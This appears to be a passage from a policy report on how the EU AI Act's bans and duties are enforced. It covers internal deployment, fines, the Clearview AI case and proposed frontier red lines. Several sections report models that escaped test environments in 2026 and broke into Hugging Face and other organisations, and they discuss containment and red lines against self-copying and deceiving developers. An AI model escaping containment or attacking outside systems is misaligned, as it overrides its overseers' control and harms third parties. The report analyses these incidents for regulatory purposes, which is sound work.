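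In practice the stages overlap, because companies test throughout and often work with unfinished versions. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. He also cites an estimate from early 2026 that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

### The exclusions for research

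Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a system or model before its release or first use. A company may build a social scoring system, test it on invented citizens and throw it away without breaching Article 5. If the company used real people's records, data protection law would still apply.

This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. For example, a developer may try out emotion recognition software on actors in a studio, but a week's trial on a client's call-centre staff falls under the Act, and probably under the ban in point (f).

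A second exclusion, in Article 2(6), covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It still applies once a system is in use, so its limits matter more than those of the first exclusion. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the Act's preamble contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. On that reading, a model that helps a company build its next product would not qualify.

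He borrows a way to draw the boundary from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. His closest equivalent in AI is a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study how the behaviour arises. He concedes that size may be a poor guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but is used purely for science.

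### Duties that may start before release

Providers of models with systemic risk have duties separate from the bans. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model reaches the Act's threshold, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The threshold is 10²⁵ calculations during training, and a provider can usually predict when a model will reach it because the computing power has to be reserved in advance. Under Article 55, providers must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

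The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and mitigate risk runs from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 of the Act gives this position some support, since it mentions risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the voluntary Code of Practice under the Act, whose signatories promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

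Other provisions support the opposite view. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and under recital 97 the duties apply once a model is on the market. On this reading, the laboratory in the example has no general-purpose model in January, so Article 55 does not apply to it then.

The two views can be partly reconciled. When the laboratory releases its model in September, it might have to show that it has assessed the risks since January. But if it never released the model, it would never have to show anything, so the disagreement matters most for models that companies do not release.

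### Models that never leave the company

The Act does not say whether it covers internal deployment. Pistillo considers the question open but thinks the Act can plausibly be read to cover most of it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use in the EU. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, if the laboratory's engineers in Dublin start using the model through an internal coding assistant in June, the laboratory's duties would begin then.

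The laboratory could reply that the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This defence would be good for a model that summarises meetings, but much weaker for one that writes the code of the laboratory's next commercial product.

Pistillo adds that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable ones. Even on the broad reading, the Act would probably not apply if staff used the model only in California and nobody used its output in the EU.

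Most of this argument doesn't arise under California's SB 53, because the law explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The models compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI later stated in a technical report that a research model available only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role" in the incident.

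On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, Associated Press). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Among other things, it asked whether models run in environments that the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the two companies'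 cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The AI Office had sent both companies requests after judging the documents they volunteered insufficient.

On 4 December, Bloomberg and then Reuters reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, but neither had opened as of 6 December. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

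### Whether the Act covers an escape

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to say that a company put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his argument and an unnamed Commission official's reply that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU.

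The comparison explains why somebody should be responsible, but the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not depend on a test's effects. The official's position is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that providers' duties begin with training. If they do, the Commission does not need to wait for an escape before acting.

The rule on real-world testing does not clearly help the Commission either. An agent that attacks a real company has acted outside the simulation, but the Act's definition describes a planned test of a system for its intended purpose. OpenAI could answer that it had planned a test in a closed environment and that the containment failed.

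People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is a better argument. The breach would then be the poor assessment before the test, and the Commission would not have to show that anyone had put the agent into service. It would still have to show that Article 55 applied at the time. For OpenAI's internal research model, that could depend on who in the company had been using it, where, and for what. If any of the other models involved was already on the market, the exclusion in Article 2(8) would not cover its test, because it applies only to testing before release.

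The duty to report incidents raises the same problem. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face incident reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. In May 2026, OpenAI's models had left another test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code. Soares writes that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident and that OpenAI failed to do so. If that is right, at least one duty already covers some events during testing.

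Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He compared the problem with the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets manufacturers argue in their defence that they lost control of a product unwillingly. He asked whether such a defence should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent the escape.

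A new law could settle most of this by treating a model as released once it acts on computers outside the developer's control, whether or not the developer intended it to. The developer would then be as responsible for a model that escaped as for one it launched. The drafters would still need to exempt tests on outside systems whose owners had agreed to take part.

### Why release works for social scoring

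Release is a sensible starting point for the ban on social scoring because a score affects no one until someone acts on it. A contractor can spend a year developing a fraud score for a welfare agency without changing any family's allowance. Release also leaves evidence, such as a contract and an invoice. If the score is illegal, an authority can order the agency to stop using it and to reconsider the affected families' cases. Some families will have suffered by then, but the harm accumulates case by case, so the authority can limit it.

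A model that can break into computer networks may do damage while still in the laboratory. A test can go wrong, an employee can misuse the model, or thieves can copy it. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was internal to OpenAI, which had never offered it to anyone, so Hugging Face had no chance to refuse it.

The remedies in the AI Act are also written for products. The AI Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, but this achieves little if the model was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that even when a model has been released, its provider can say it has shut that model down and moved to another.

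Pistillo points out that a company may also keep some models internal for their entire lifetime. The Hugging Face incident suggests that doing so does not make them safe.

A ban that began at release would permit that arrangement. A company could legally keep a model it was barred from releasing and use it to develop the next one. The ban might encourage this, because a company that could not sell a model would still want some return on what it spent on training. The public would gain some protection, since criminals could not subscribe to the model, but outsiders would know very little about what the model was doing.

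### What an outsider can observe, and what research would lose

An earlier starting point for a ban is useful only if someone outside the company can tell when the company has reached it. Starting earlier may also prevent research that makes models safer.

| Starting point | What an outsider can observe | Cost to legitimate research |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Chips, electricity and computing contracts, but not the model's future abilities | Very high, because developers cannot be sure in advance what a model will be able to do |
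| Testing | Almost nothing unless the developer reports it or admits evaluators | Very high, because testing is how developers discover danger |
| Internal use | Little from outside; access records and staff accounts during an inspection | Moderate, because the company can still study the model but not put it to work |
| Release | The product itself, which an inspector can test | Low |
| Use by others | Complaints, incidents and users' own records | Lowest |

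Training is the easiest of the early stages to detect, but a ban on a capability could not sensibly begin there, because a laboratory might break the law without knowing it and find out only later. Legislators could instead prohibit training intended to produce the capability, but regulators would then have to prove intent, and a general-purpose model might acquire the capability even if no one intended it to.

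A ban that began at testing would be worse, because the more thoroughly a laboratory looked for dangerous abilities, the more likely it would be to incriminate itself. A laboratory that ran no tests could claim ignorance. Depending on its wording, such a ban could also forbid model organisms (models deliberately trained to behave badly), which researchers need to find out whether safety training removes bad behaviour or merely hides it.

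Internal use is a better place for the prohibition to begin, because by then the company has had a chance to test the model and is choosing to rely on it. But internal use is hard for outsiders to observe. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed to give the EU access to its Mythos model only in June 2026, after months of requests, and in that case outsiders at least knew the model existed. According to Euronews, the independent experts who advise the Commission have warned that many laboratory incidents may go unreported.

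Legislators could have different obligations start at different stages. They could require a developer to notify the authority before a large training run, and the authority could check these notices against chip purchases and electricity use. During testing, they could require the developer to isolate the model and report any escape. Pandit has suggested a similar measure, restricting models' internet access until the developer has fixed a safety problem. The ban itself could begin when the developer gives the model to anyone beyond a named evaluation team, or connects it to systems outside the test environment.

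An exemption for research could follow REACH by requiring controlled conditions, but replace the one-tonne limit with a limit on computing power. Universities could then study small misbehaving models without asking permission. The computing limit would be unreliable in biology, where a small specialised model might be dangerous, so the drafters would need a separate rule for such models.

A laboratory that tested only in sealed environments could underestimate its model and release it when it should not. Some of what an agent can do depends on internet access, and a sealed copy of a company network is never quite like the original. The law should therefore allow some tests with outside connections, but only with the authority's approval and with someone watching who can cut the connection.

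## Who enforces the bans, and what enforcement has achieved

By early December 2026, no authority was known to have fined anyone for breaking Article 5. Authorities had been able to pursue breaches for only four months, and many governments had been slow to appoint theirs. The best evidence of how such a ban works against an uncooperative company comes from data protection law. European authorities have spent years using it to pursue Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces.

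### Which authority is responsible

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 5. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, lists their main powers as requesting documents, evaluating systems and imposing fines.

Each country decides how to divide enforcement among its authorities, and Denmark uses three. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, the digital agency handles manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, face scraping and emotion recognition. The data protection authority handles crime prediction and biometric categorisation, and the body that administers the courts has a smaller role. A complaint about face scraping therefore goes to the digital agency, although data protection authorities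 have far more experience with it.

The amending law of July 2026 made the AI Office solely responsible for two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company, or another in its group, develops both the model and the system. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Exceptions include systems that police forces provide. Grok, as built into X, would fall into both groups.

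| Who is under suspicion | Who investigates |
|---|---|
| The maker of a companion app that runs on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| The developer of both a general-purpose model and the chatbot built on it | AI Office |
| A very large social network with a built-in image generator | AI Office |
| An employer that uses a chatbot to infer its staff's emotions | National market surveillance authority |
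| A police force that scans a crowd | Data protection authority or a similarly independent body |
| An EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

One product can involve two authorities. If a Belgian employer uses a general chatbot to analyse its employees' voices, a Belgian authority investigates the employer and the AI Office investigates the chatbot's provider. They could reach different conclusions about whether the analysis is illegal.

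Any country where the companion app is available could act against it, but each could also wait for another to do so. Under the GDPR, one national authority usually leads a cross-border case, and the others must cooperate with it. Marcelin notes that the AI Act has no equivalent for AI systems and that researchers expect uneven enforcement.

### From a complaint to a fine

Suppose in January 2027 a woman in Ghent finds that the image tool of a very large social network has turned her holiday photograph into a realistic nude. Article 85 of the Act lets any person or organisation complain about a suspected breach, so a women's rights group could complain even if she preferred not to.

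She writes to the Belgian market surveillance authority, which cannot investigate the network itself. Under the amending law by the European Parliament and Council, the authority can ask the AI Office to act. The request must go through Belgium's single point of contact, name the provider, describe the facts and give solid reasons for suspecting a breach. If the request arrives on 1 February, the AI Office must say by 1 June whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. She could also have complained to the AI Office directly, but the four-month deadline would not have applied.

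The AI Office can start with a simple request for information. The network may decline to answer, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the AI Office makes the request by formal decision, the network has to reply. The AI Office can also order access to the image tool, require the network to preserve documents, and inspect offices in the EU, though not in California. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge checks that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the investigation is necessary.

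Once the AI Office opens a formal investigation, the network may offer commitments, such as a better filter and a faster response to reports. If the AI Office accepts the commitments, they become binding and the case ends without a fine. The AI Office can reopen the case if the network breaks its commitments or gave incorrect information.

If there is no such agreement, the AI Office sends the network its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The network can see the file, apart from confidential material, and respond. The AI Office then orders the network to comply and may fine it. It must publish the decision and name the company. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

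The investigation itself has no deadline, so the case could take years. The money goes into the EU budget, not to the woman, and she has no right to see the file. She would have to sue the network in a national court to get compensation.

Under the rules as written, the process would be shorter if a small website had made the picture with another company's model. The Belgian authority could then investigate the case itself and give the operator at most 15 working days to correct the breach or withdraw the system. If the problem crossed borders, the authority would inform the other countries, which would have 30 days to object instead of the usual three months. If one objected, the Commission would have 60 days to settle the dispute.

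### Whistleblowers and consumer groups

Victims can complain about a picture they have seen, but not about an input to a secret score, because they don't know it was used. Evidence of such an input usually has to come from someone inside the organisation, such as an analyst who knows that a welfare agency's fraud score uses nationality.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act they learn about through work. It covers employees, contractors and job applicants, among others, and forbids employers to retaliate against them. A national authority that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. A whistleblower is therefore entitled to feedback, whereas the Act only requires authorities to take an ordinary complaint into account.

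The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, nine months before the whistleblower directive's protection extended to the AI Act. During those months, an employee whose report concerned only the AI Act had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection. Anonymity is difficult to keep in a small team, where a manager can often guess who knew.

Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, which has been on the list of laws covered by such actions since 27 July 2026. Such an action could help when each victim's loss is small, as with a scam that takes €40 from each of 50,000 people. The organisation would still have to prove a breach of the ban, including its condition of significant harm.

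### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

| Company | Worldwide turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
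|---|---|---|---|
| Small app developer | €10 million | €700,000 | €700,000 |
| Software company with 300 employees | €60 million | €4.2 million | €35 million |
| Large software company | €500 million | €35 million | €35 million |
| Global platform | €100 billion | €7 billion | €7 billion |

Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses that these are maximums. The actual amount depends on factors such as how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the company cooperated.

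The maximum fine jumps abruptly between the first two rows. A company generally counts as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. A company with 249 employees and a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum fine of €3.5 million, and hiring one more person raises it to €35 million. The amending law extended the lower figure to small mid-caps, which are companies just above the size limit, but the European Parliament and Council applied this only to breaches of the Act other than the bans.

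Each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so they may face no fine. This particularly weakens the bans on social scoring and live facial recognition, since welfare agencies and police forces are among their most obvious targets. A regulator can still order a public body to stop a banned practice.

Providers of general-purpose models face a lower maximum fine for breaching their own duties, €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with €1.4 billion for a prohibited practice. The maximum fine for offering an image tool that digitally undresses people would be more than twice the maximum for failing to assess whether a model could help with a biological attack.

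For systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose daily payments to make a company do what it requires, such as grant access to a system. The limit is 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the same developer. In an ordinary investigation, daily payments may be more useful than a large fine, because the company saves money by complying sooner.

### Staff and contact points

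Governments had to designate their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the European Commission's list contained eight of the 27 contact points, according to Marcelin. The list may undercount, since a country could appoint an authority before appearing on it. But in May the Commission wrote that countries were still designating their authorities, and according to the preamble to the July amendment, delays in setting up national bodies made compliance more burdensome.

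Denmark's parliament passed the EU's first law implementing the AI Act on 8 May 2025, as PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation* reports. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that the Danish act so far deals only with enforcing Article 5. Other governments could have done the same and left the longer rules on high-risk systems for later.

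A national authority has to go through its country's contact point to ask the AI Office to investigate a large platform. A government that is late in setting one up can therefore delay complaints that the AI Office would handle, as well as its own country's cases.

The AI Office is also short of resources. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The office has other staff who work on other rules. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had already warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks, and two months later the amending law gave it more tasks. That law promises the office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but gives no figure.

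To supplement its staff, the AI Office can legally appoint outside experts and ask national authorities to carry out inspections for it. It can also recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules. It still needs experienced employees to decide what to ask the experts and to judge their answers. The law also cannot supply access that a company withholds, as the long wait for Anthropic's Mythos model showed.

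The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses concerns with a model's provider before using its formal powers. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, expects these to continue and perhaps intensify. Dialogue makes sense for a small office dealing with companies that want to stay in the European market, and it may fix a problem faster than litigation would. The AI Office must publish formal decisions on AI systems, but other companies learn little from a conversation that ends in a quiet correction and sets no precedent.

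### What the Commission's review could find

The European Commission's May 2026 review is the first official attempt to judge whether Article 5 bans the right practices. The Commission considers a new ban only if a practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, Article 5 does not cover it, and other EU law leaves a gap. To find such practices, the Commission consulted governments and the public and examined a database of AI incidents.

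The public consultation received 547 responses between June and July 2025, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions. The others weren't necessarily satisfied with the existing list of prohibitions, because the consultation was mainly about high-risk systems and the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question on Article 5 as considering the list sufficient.

The OECD's incident database uses AI to collect cases, mostly from news reports. Almost half of the 3,791 incidents the Commission examined, including copyright disputes, fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 10% concerned products such as medical devices and self-driving cars. The Commission selected around 30%, or roughly 1,140, for closer analysis, and about two thirds of those, roughly 760, were relevant to Article 5.

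These figures do not show that prohibited practices occurred 760 times, because the database covers the whole world, the reports are brief and unverified, and the Commission often lacked the information to tell whether a ban applied. The figures may also miss much of what Article 5 is meant to stop. Newspapers are likely to report a sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl, because she and her classmates have seen it, but much less likely to report a welfare score that secretly uses nationality.

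The review also excluded hypothetical incidents that had caused no harm by the time they were reported. That is reasonable for a list of practices already in use, but a regulator using the same method to look for dangerous model capabilities would find them only after they had caused harm.

Apart from the sexual material that has since been banned, the Commission did not change the list of banned practices. It marked several practices for monitoring, including addictive design, companion chatbots and the use of emotion recognition in migration. It thinks the existing bans on manipulation already cover the worst cases of addictive design and companion chatbots, but no authority had yet tested this view.

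The main conclusion of the European Commission's review is that there is too little practical experience to judge the bans. The Commission wrote that a fuller evaluation would be possible once the bans had applied for at least a year and common problems had started to appear. When it wrote this, the eight original bans had already applied for 15 months, but without public enforcement there were almost no cases to study. The next review is due in 2026 and will have at most a few months of enforcement to draw on.

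### Inspections, a warning and fines that never happened

Denmark has gone furthest in using the bans. In September 2026, its Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, in telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*). Telemarketing is a sensible place to look because software that monitors sales calls may infer an employee's emotions from their voice. Such inspections do not depend on a victim's complaint, which matters when employees fear for their jobs or do not know what the software does.

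Italy's data protection authority dealt with a related product under an older law, the GDPR. On 14 May 2026, it closed an investigation into Myndoor, whose AI plug-in detects stress on workplace messaging platforms. It found no violation but issued a warning, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian Data Protection Authority closed investigation into Myndoor but issued warning*. A tool that reads only text messages would probably escape the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition because it uses no biometric data, but the GDPR covers personal data of any kind.

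The EU AI Office's best-known inquiries, into the laboratory incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, are about the duties of model providers, not Article 5.

Some compliance websites nevertheless describe fines in detail. *First EU AI Act Fines Issued* (2026), an article on Praesum.ai, reports that the European Commission made three decisions on 14 February 2026, imposing fines totalling €18.4 million for missing documentation on high-risk systems. This cannot be right, because the requirements for those systems still do not apply, and the Commission wrote three months after the supposed fines that enforcement of the bans had not begun either. A company that relied on the article could spend its compliance budget on the wrong rules.

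### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, founded in New York in 2017, copies photographs of faces from websites and social networks and converts each face into numbers that software can compare. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a photograph of an unknown person and receives matching pictures with links to where they appeared. The *New York Times* revealed the company's methods in January 2020, when Clearview had about 3 billion images. By 2024 it had more than 30 billion, according to the Dutch data protection authority.

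Several European authorities concluded that Clearview had breached the GDPR, or its British equivalent, by collecting images without a legal basis and without properly informing the people in them.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
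| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines from the four EU countries total €95.7 million, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of it. Austria's authority also found the company's conduct illegal in 2023 but imposed no fine.

The French case shows how little Clearview had to fear from further penalties. In October 2022, France's data protection authority ordered Clearview to stop collecting data about people in France and to delete what it had, and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after two months. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, so the authority added €5.2 million to what the company already owed and was not paying.

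Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It also called the Dutch decision unenforceable, and so far no one has managed to enforce it. An authority can normally seize a debtor's bank account or property in its own country, but Clearview has neither in the Netherlands. American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, even where they would enforce a private debt.

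Clearview chose to fight its fine in court in Britain. In October 2023, a tribunal cancelled the fine. It accepted that Clearview's service was related to monitoring people's behaviour, but held that the regulator had no jurisdiction because the company served only foreign police and security bodies. Two years later, a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction, because the exclusion for foreign states did not protect a private company that sold them a service. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal, so three and a half years after the fine was imposed, the courts had still not decided whether Clearview had to pay.

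Authorities have had more success with Clearview's users. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used the service without permission. The police could not claim to be outside Swedish jurisdiction. The Dutch authority later warned that Dutch organisations would also break the law by using Clearview, and said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible.

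In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with prosecutors in Vienna, relying on a provision of Austrian law that makes some data protection offences punishable by imprisonment. Prosecutors may decline to investigate. But a criminal case could affect a manager who wanted to visit Europe, even if the company has no European assets from which to collect a fine.

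Clearview did change its conduct in the United States. Illinois has a law that lets people sue companies for collecting their biometric data without consent. In 2022, Clearview settled one case under that law by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private businesses anywhere in the country. In another case, it could not afford a normal cash settlement, so it agreed to give the victims a claim to 23% of the company's value. A federal judge approved that settlement in 2025. The Illinois law applied where Clearview had its business and let victims sue without waiting for a regulator, though it was not obviously stricter than the GDPR.

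### What the ban on scraping adds

The ban in Article 5(1)(e) on building facial recognition databases covers only untargeted scraping, which the European Commission's guidelines describe as gathering as many images as possible without looking for a particular person. The ban therefore doesn't cover a search for pictures of one missing child. It also doesn't cover scraping faces to train an image generator that produces new ones, as long as nobody uses the collection to recognise people.

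The ban is simpler to apply than the GDPR, because the authority does not have to examine whether Clearview had a legitimate interest in the images or gave people enough information. Clearview has publicly described how it built its database and its purpose, so a violation would be easy to prove.

Making the violation easier to prove would not have solved the main problem, because every EU authority that ruled on Clearview's scraping under the GDPR found it illegal. The AI Act might even be weaker than the GDPR in two respects.

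The AI Act may not reach some foreign companies that the GDPR covers. The GDPR can apply to a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in Europe, even if it sells nothing there. The AI Act applies to a foreign provider if it supplies a system to the EU market or if someone uses the system's output in the EU. If Clearview really has no European customers, it could argue that the ban does not apply to it, even though its database contains the faces of many Europeans.

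The other is the size of the fine. Clearview probably counts as a small or medium-sized company, so its maximum fine would be the lower figure. With a turnover of €20 million, for example, it could be fined at most €1.4 million, less than a twentieth of the Dutch fine. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, and does not lower that limit for small companies.

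The ban is more useful against companies that want European customers. If a start-up in Lisbon tried to copy Clearview's business, the Portuguese authority could order it to withdraw the system, and a fine could be collected from its local bank account. Under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, authorities can also require that access to a website be restricted when no other effective means would stop a serious risk. Restricting access would do little to Clearview, whose customers are elsewhere, but it could hurt a nudification site that sells to people in Europe.

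The ban less clearly covers a European police force that only searches Clearview's existing database. The force could argue that only Clearview uses the scraping software. An authority could reply that the database and the software that keeps enlarging it form one system. The Swedish decision suggests that, until a court rules on this, an authority would be safer relying on data protection law.

### Wording, capacity and reach

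Unclear wording, lack of capacity and lack of reach look the same from outside, because in each case nobody pays a fine. They need different remedies, so it helps to ask how a given case would change if only one of them improved.

The wording of the ban is the main obstacle to acting against the companion chatbot that begs its users to stay. Even with unlimited staff and easy access to the company, an authority would struggle to prove that the chatbot's pleas caused significant harm. Legislators would have to change what the authority needs to prove.

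Capacity is the obstacle when the law is clear and the operator is within reach, but nobody investigates. The clearest example is a nudification site run by a company in a country without a working authority. To help the site's victims, the government would have to appoint and pay investigators; rewriting the ban would not help them. If the government kept failing to do so, the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice. The AI Office could also share its test methods with national authorities so that 27 countries don't each have to develop their own.

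With more investigators, regulators would have issued more decisions against Clearview, and the company would have ignored those too. To enforce a ban on a company abroad, regulators need leverage over something it cannot move out of their reach, such as its local customers, the payment companies it relies on, or managers who want to travel. Authorities in its home country can also help. European regulators could not collect their fines from Clearview, but people in Illinois could sue it.

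None of these causes fully explains Hungary, where the Commission could have gone to court over facial recognition without waiting for a national authority. Political reluctance can also stop enforcement, but it is hard for outsiders to prove because a cautious regulator and an unwilling one act much the same.

It is easier to enforce a ban against the largest AI developers than against Clearview because they earn money in Europe that they would lose if they were shut out. The AI Office's main problem with them is too few staff, since a few dozen people have to check the work of companies that employ thousands. But a developer that never sells in Europe could treat a European fine as Clearview has. Binding that developer would also require the support of the country where it keeps its staff, money and computers.

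## Proposed red lines for frontier AI, and whether the European experience applies to them

A developer that earns nothing in Europe can ignore a European fine, so campaigners want governments to agree on international red lines for frontier AI. In September 2025, the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an agreement "by the end of 2026". Less than four weeks before that deadline, governments have promised to test models and warn each other about incidents but have not published an agreed list of prohibitions.

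### Use, behaviour, capability or development

Supporters of frontier red lines disagree about what should trigger them.

| Trigger | Example | What an authority would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A government lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons | How the government uses the system |
| Behaviour | A model copies itself to another computer without permission | That the model did it |
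| Capability | A model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon | That the model could do it, even if it never has |
| Development | A company tries to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human | What the company is building, before it exists |

WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, asked UN members in September 2025 for a binding agreement to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed the same principle in 2024, though not in a treaty. Hardly anyone argues against it, but a breach could be hard to prove. For example, if software recommended a launch and an officer had three minutes to approve it, a human would still formally have made the decision.

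Experts discussed this problem in London in December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on the session, warns that outsiders will struggle to tell real human control from "rubber-stamping" of whatever a model proposes. The 76 participants, from 16 countries, discussed red lines in seven areas, from child safety to cyberattacks. The report's ideas had notable support but not full consensus.

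Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and others proposed a well-known list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. The list would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking undue power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks, or deceiving their developers about any of this.

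The scientists' red line on power applies to what a system does, but those on self-copying and cyberattacks apply to what it is "able to" do. The difference began to matter in practice in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A ban on the behaviour would cover that incident, while a ban on the ability could cover every equally skilled model, including one that a security company uses to find weaknesses in its customers' networks.

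The scientists wanted no system to "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Whether an increase is substantial depends on what the person could do without the model, which might add a great deal to what a student can find with a search engine but nothing to what a virologist already knows. The London participants instead discussed forbidding models to give such help, for example by blocking protein sequences that someone could use in a weapon. A model that always refused to help would comply with the London rule, but it might still break the scientists' rule if someone could remove the refusals.

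The most far-reaching proposals would ban development. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits.

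The precursors are included because a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But traits that appear early enough to serve as a warning may also appear in harmless products. The magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. By then, Casar was prioritising a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

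Even that ban would be hard to draft. According to The Future Society, participants in London noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI, so any limit would be contentious. They also discussed prohibiting models from updating their own parameters while in use. An inspector could check for that more easily than for whether a company's research had become "recursive". However, some harmless systems also update themselves in use, such as a spam filter that learns from each message.

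### What governments have agreed by December 2026

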